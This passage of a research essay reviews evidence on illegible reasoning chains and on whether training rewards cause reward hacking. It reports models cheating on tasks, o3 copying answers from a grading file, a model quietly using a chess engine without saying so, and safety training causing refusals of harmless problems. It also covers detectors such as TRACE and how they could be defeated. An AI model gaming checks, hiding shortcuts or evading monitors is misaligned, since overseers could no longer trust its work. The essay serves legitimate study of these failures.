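For a time, unreadable reasoning seemed common well beyond OpenAI's models. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often lapsed into nonsense before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models were easier to read. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30 on GPQA questions, and 29.4% of its chains scored above 7. Cutting the reasoning off at a certain level of illegibility reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the nonsense was useful.

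The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had read many of R1's chains of thought and found them fluent, but the examples in Jose's paper looked like the output of a badly configured server. One begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". R1's weights are public, so many companies run it, and Jose had used a service that passes requests on to them. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same 100 questions, three attempts at each and the same grader, but with a different company running the model.

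| | Original provider (Targon) | New provider (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring above 5 | Common | None |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't explain the result. The accuracy figures help show which copy was faulty. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original provider's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new provider's. If illegible reasoning had worked better for R1, the copy without it should have done worse.

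Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad serving had contaminated the results, so the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose also acknowledged that the grader had scored some readable but difficult chains too high, and that it would have been better to check each provider's accuracy beforehand. Someone else who replied to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* had struggled to reproduce the R1 result.

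Jose still thought illegible reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help it most. In a larger test of 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose had found almost no overall relationship between legibility and correctness. nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun didn't settle whether illegible reasoning helps, and only suspected that it was useless. The rerun also covered only R1. Jose thought the QwQ result was less likely to depend on the provider, but wasn't confident. DeepSeek itself had described R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read.

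### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes for odd language, and these lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Odd wording saves tokens, and removing it costs accuracy |
| Drift without pressure | Wording changes gradually and differently in each training run |
| Leftovers of training | Odd text spreads when it happens to accompany success, and removing it changes few answers |
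| Serving faults | Odd text depends on who runs the model, and comes with lower accuracy |

Efficiency seems to explain at most some of the odd language. A model under pressure to be brief might invent a compact language, and the coin-flip abbreviations are an example of sorts. But DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty, often uses shorthand that saves no tokens. In one puzzle about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. o3's tendency to repeat a word several times in a row is even harder to explain as compression.

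V3.2's shorthand looks more like an imitation of people's hasty notes. In one chain it wrote the Chinese phrase 也不知道 ("also don't know") with the wrong last character, 到 instead of 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so this is an easy mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

A model's language can drift even when the new wording has no advantage, because under an outcome reward the model can change its wording freely as long as its answers stay right. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model's output, and prove that outcome training places no upper limit on it. Imitating a fixed set of examples does limit it. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that unlimited drift is possible, not that training will cause it.

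They also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reachable reward, and take this to suggest that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers both the reasoning and the final answer. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would write but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is about 0.43 nats. With one error in a million answers, its drift is about 2.3 nats, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning is still ordinary human prose. Sullivan and Koller reply that if human reasoning leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same words and then answers correctly must have changed what the words mean. But a model can also reason better than people usually do without changing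 what the words mean.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics problems, either with an outcome reward or by imitating written solutions, and repeated each combination of model and method five times. Other small models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the solutions were harder to follow after outcome training than after imitation, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference, but it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. The researchers infer that drift happens when a model has to discover new behaviour.

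The Llama and Gemma solutions were also harder for other outcome-trained runs of the same model to follow, which fits the prediction that each run drifts in its own direction. But the outcome-trained Llama solved only 23% of the problems, so some of its solutions may have been hard to follow because the reasoning was bad. One printed example is in plain English but confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog.

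The leftovers explanation has some support. Meta reported that gibberish usually lowered a coding model's reward and became rarer early in training. It sometimes increased later, when a few attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. Jose found that cutting off illegible reasoning reduced accuracy, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the cut may also have removed readable work that came later, and faulty serving affected at least part of the data.

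Serving faults are the best explanation of the R1 result, but they should garble final answers as well as reasoning, and Jose described the final answers as coherent. Milder changes in how a company runs a model can also affect its reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that storing a model's numbers at lower precision, with no further training, generally made its chains of thought longer and its answers less accurate.

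Serving faults probably don't explain o3's odd language, since OpenAI runs the model itself. In versions of o3 that OpenAI saved before safety training, the wording had already drifted during reinforcement learning for capabilities, and some ordinary words had taken on new meanings. But according to a researcher who studied these versions, the extreme repetition of words like "disclaim" and "illusions" appeared almost entirely after safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning. If so, outcome rewards allowed the drift, but the repetition came mainly from a later stage of training.

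## Testing whether the reward is the cause

The repeated words in o3's chains of thought could easily have passed for a side effect of outcome rewards, but they appeared mainly after a later stage of training. To call a mismatched reward the root cause of bad reasoning, a researcher needs evidence for four conditions:

1. The gap between the proxy reward and good reasoning was measurable before training.
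2. The damage appears when a model trains on the proxy, but not when an identical copy trains on a better reward.
3. The damage grows as training continues.
4. Repairing the specific flaw in the reward shrinks the damage.

Measuring the gap first matters because every reward has flaws, and someone who starts from a damaged model can nearly always find one to blame. An early measurement can still underestimate the gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

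Training two copies of a model with different rewards rules out anything the runs share as the cause of a difference between them, but only if the other settings match. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, one checker accepted a different wrong answer for each question. In all ten runs, training made these errors a smaller share of accepted answers at the three lowest learning rates and a larger share at the two highest. A researcher who changed both the learning rate and the reward could easily attribute the result to the wrong one.

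Growth during training is weak evidence on its own, since GRPO's length bias also has more effect as training goes on. The overall share of accepted answers that are wrong can also grow when the share for each question stays the same. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of a model's answers to question A, half of them wrong, and 50% of its answers to question B, a tenth of them wrong. If the model answers both questions equally often, 17% of all accepted answers are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both questions but leaves each question's share unchanged, the overall share rises to 30%. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the share separately for each question.

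Repairing the suspected flaw in a proxy reward is a more specific test than switching to a better reward, which may help for unrelated reasons. For example, the rubric reward that reduced miracle steps also passed on knowledge from a much stronger model. If the better reward differs from the proxy only in lacking the suspected flaw, one pair of runs can test both conditions.

A bad chain of thought in a released model meets none of the four conditions. Suppose the model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. Outsiders usually don't know what reward it was trained on, and they have no copy trained on a different one. They see the model at only one point in its training, and they can't fix the reward and retrain it. The model may have learned the trick from a web page or a fine-tuning example. If the text is garbled, the server may be the cause, as it was with DeepSeek-R1. Finding a thousand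 such chains would show that the problem is common, but not what caused it.

### Sibling models

Outsiders can compare related models that had different training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, with shortcuts available. One task was to extract certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 used two calls by finding a file of grading data and copying the answers from it. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

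The closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on examples, whereas R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and the gap between the two models was similar in all four kinds of task. The figures for each kind are puzzling. Thaman describes ten six-step task instances of each kind, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet he reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3. The overall gap is large enough that its direction is probably right.

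Thaman calls the comparison observational, because everything after pretraining differed between the two models. Training on R1-Zero's reward may have increased its use of shortcuts, or V3's fine-tuning may have reduced V3's. R1-Zero's reward also came from mathematics and code with checkable answers, and nobody measured beforehand whether it favoured shortcuts like these. Other companies' models show the same pattern, with 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, but they differ in even more ways. The two Claude models at 0% also went through reinforcement learning as part of a broader mix of training, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce high rates.

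Thaman also tested tasks where the honest solution took more work, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. Closing the loopholes cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. However, this fixed the test and left the models' training rewards unchanged. It shows that models need an opportunity to cheat, but not why some take it more often.

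### Weak and repaired code tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained ten copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python problems from MBPP, changing only the reward. For five copies, the reward was based on MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs pass. For the other five, it was based on the extra tests from another project, MBPP+, which adds about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before seeing the results, and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

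Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This audit takes little compute, and it predicted on which problems faulty programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it marked as leaky, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

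The gap was measurable in advance, but the expected damage did not appear. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the copies trained on them were only 0.2 percentage points behind on new problems. Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit of this deficit at 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15%. It did not grow in 800-step runs of the other two models either, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

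Zhang found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the problem with the most mistakes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick, such as writing a lookup table, for training to reinforce. When a right and a wrong program in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong one.

The extra tests had faults too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests had errors or the problem's requirements were disputed. The experiment therefore compared a weak reward with a better but still imperfect one, and it measured programs rather than the reasoning behind them. Still, it is good evidence that training can reward many wrong programs without making a model worse, at least in small models and short training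 runs.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can also exploit a loophole while writing a chain of thought that looks innocent. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced a test for this called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). They reason that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that does it can earn the reward early. They cut the chain at various points, make the model answer at once and record the average reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

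TRACE = ∫₀¹ E[R̃ | first fraction s of the chain] ds

If a leaked answer lets the model earn the reward 90% of the time wherever the researchers cut its chain of thought, the score is 0.9. If the model earns nothing until it has written 80% of the chain, and succeeds 90% of the time after that, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The researchers flag a response if it scores higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

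To test this, they trained models on mathematics problems whose answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem ID numbers. The models learned to copy the number and write a plausible derivation. They identified these cases by replacing the number with a wrong one and checking whether the model then got the problem wrong. TRACE detected these cases in a 3-billion-parameter model with an F1 score of nearly 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the chains of thought. On code, TRACE reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the chains of thought stayed below 0.1.

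The TRACE score of a copy trained without the loophole stayed low, while that of the model trained with it rose. Chain length and KL divergence changed similarly in both models, so neither measure would have revealed the hacking.

TRACE has several limitations. A capable model can simplify 16/64 before it writes any reasoning, so it scores high whether it then divides by 16 or crosses out the sixes. The same can happen on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess early. Overthinking also inflates the score, because the model keeps writing after it could have answered. If the model already exploited loopholes before training, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses cases. TRACE would probably also miss an invalid derivation that the model depends on to reach its answer, because the reward then arrives late, as it does with valid reasoning.

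Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, found that TRACE's F1 score was about 0.6 on multiple-choice logic problems and at most 0.53 early in mathematics training, when hacking was just beginning. Their method reached about 0.8 on the logic problems. It computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make each chain of thought more probable, sorts the chains into two clusters by these changes, and has a strong model inspect 16 examples from each cluster. It worked less well once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

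Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a model to use the loophole only after writing out the full chain of thought, which would defeat the test.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures when a model's early answers start to match its own final answer, which doesn't require a reward. On 50 grade-school problems, a small model typically settled on its answer after 73% of the chain, but after only 3% when the prompt contained the right answer. On some easy problems it settled early even without the hint, so Shen and colleagues treat an early answer as a reason to inspect the chain rather than as proof of hacking. Neither method can show whether the model learned the shortcut from a reward.

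### Imitated examples and old habits

A model can learn bad reasoning from examples before reinforcement learning begins. In Countdown-Code, a small share of cheating examples was enough for reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B cheat almost every time. The model learned to cheat from the examples and the reward made cheating more common, so calling either one the root cause would be misleading. According to Gupta and Joshi, filtering the examples by whether they were truly correct, instead of by whether they passed, removed the cheating learned from them.

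Habits from pretraining are harder to separate from the reward's effects, because training can strengthen them even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded right answers. The gain from random rewards is surprising because a random reward has zero covariance with every habit, so by the covariance rule no habit should become more common on average.

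Researchers disagree about why spurious rewards improve Qwen models' accuracy. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify whatever the model already does often. Here that was writing code while reasoning, which tends to help Qwen models get the right answer. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses that did this rose from about 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

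*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that the training activates memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite some support for this. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains also mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

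Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, when its training had moved on to more carefully selected data. They then trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each source of responses:

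| Who wrote the responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the starting model must matter as well as the reward. The averages are much smaller than the best results, so the best results are partly luck. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

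These results concern improvements, but the same caution applies when reasoning gets worse. If a model starts skipping steps during training, a run with random rewards can help show whether it would have done so anyway. The lottery in the bluffing experiments had a similar purpose. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward runs and tests on more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so some apparent effects of rewards may be specific to Qwen.

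### Less variety, and the cost of safety training

Training can also make a model's attempts less varied, so that it stops trying approaches that would have solved some problems. This can happen even when the reward treats two approaches equally. Li and colleagues give the rate for a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. For two accepted answers to one question, with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

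d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)

where V is the total probability of all accepted answers. Suppose a model crosses out the sixes in 30% of its attempts and divides by 16 in 20%, and the rest of its attempts are wrong. The rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so crossing out the sixes pulls ahead. If the two percentages were reversed, dividing by 16 would pull ahead. The reward fails to favour the valid method, but the model's starting habits determine which method wins.

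Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers trained three models with rewards the models generated themselves. Across the three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added the ability to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. That reward was a proxy, so the result doesn't separate the loss of variety from the effects of a bad reward. Repeating the training with an accurate reward would help to separate them.

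Safety training could also reduce accuracy, for example if a model learns to refuse harmless chemistry problems because they resemble dangerous ones. The closest evidence comes from the models fine-tuned to abstain, one of which skipped more than half of the answerable questions. To measure the effect on reasoning, a developer would have to test the same model just before and just after its safety training. Outsiders usually see only the final model, so they could easily blame an earlier outcome reward for a drop in accuracy that safety training caused. If the safety training used reinforcement learning, a mismatched reward might still be the cause, but it would be the reward used in safety training rather than the earlier one.

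### When the task is ambiguous

All four conditions assume that the researcher knows the true objective. A chess test from November 2026 illustrates why this assumption matters. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played against a strong chess engine. The prompt described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The model could run an engine to choose its own moves. It did so in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned using the engine in its final reply.

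Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a file that defined them as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. In all five games, the model read the file first, played without the engine and lost. Hoang next tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Depending on the wording, the model used the engine in zero to three of the ten games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

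The samples are small. Zero games out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but not with a rate near the original 100%. Hoang concludes that the model may have failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly broken one. This seems plausible for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. The five losses support Hoang's explanation, because the model gave up any real chance of a point under the stated scoring. However, the model may have taken the definition as a clue to what the grader would check.

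Brendan Long, a commenter, objected that people need to know in advance that an AI will do what they intend, and can't try every phrasing to find one that works. This is a good reason to worry about the behaviour even if it came from a genuine misreading of the task, but it doesn't make the behaviour evidence of a mismatched training reward.

Earlier chess results have the same ambiguity. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues instructed models to win against a chess engine. They found that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. Reasoning models may be more willing to cheat, or they may take an instruction to win more literally.

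If reasonable people disagree about whether an engine is allowed, nobody can measure the gap between the reward and the true objective. Developers can avoid this by writing down what counts as a legitimate solution before training starts.

### How the mechanisms compare

Most rows in this table combine several experiments, so a row of yeses doesn't mean any single experiment met all four conditions. The policy-gate study, in which a program computed the exact score, probably comes closest.

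| Mechanism | Gap measured before training? | Worse than under a better reward? | Grows with training? | Shrinks after repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid steps under answer-only rewards | Not in the training studies | Yes, compared with a rubric reward | No; validity rose in one study | Partly; fewer miracle steps but more minor errors |
| Unused reasoning under answer-only rewards | Not in the training studies | Yes, compared with a reward for using it | On about half of the tasks | Yes, in the same comparison |
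| Checkers with errors a model can repeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak tests for short Python problems | Yes | No detectable loss | No | Only the inflated reward shrank |
| Step scores | Yes, by editing solutions | Yes, when summed | Yes | Partly; some repaired runs failed later |
| Rewards for guessing or bluffing | Yes, from the payoffs and success rates | Yes | Often, though some runs recovered | Yes |
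| Human and model judges | Yes, as wrong work approved | Yes | Yes, with a weak rubric judge | Partly; a stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric |
| Rewards that conflict over the reasoning text | Yes, by classifying the rewards | Yes | Yes, under a length penalty | Partly |
| Long wrong answers under GRPO | No gap involved | No; both runs had the same reward | Yes | No; correcting the algorithm helped |
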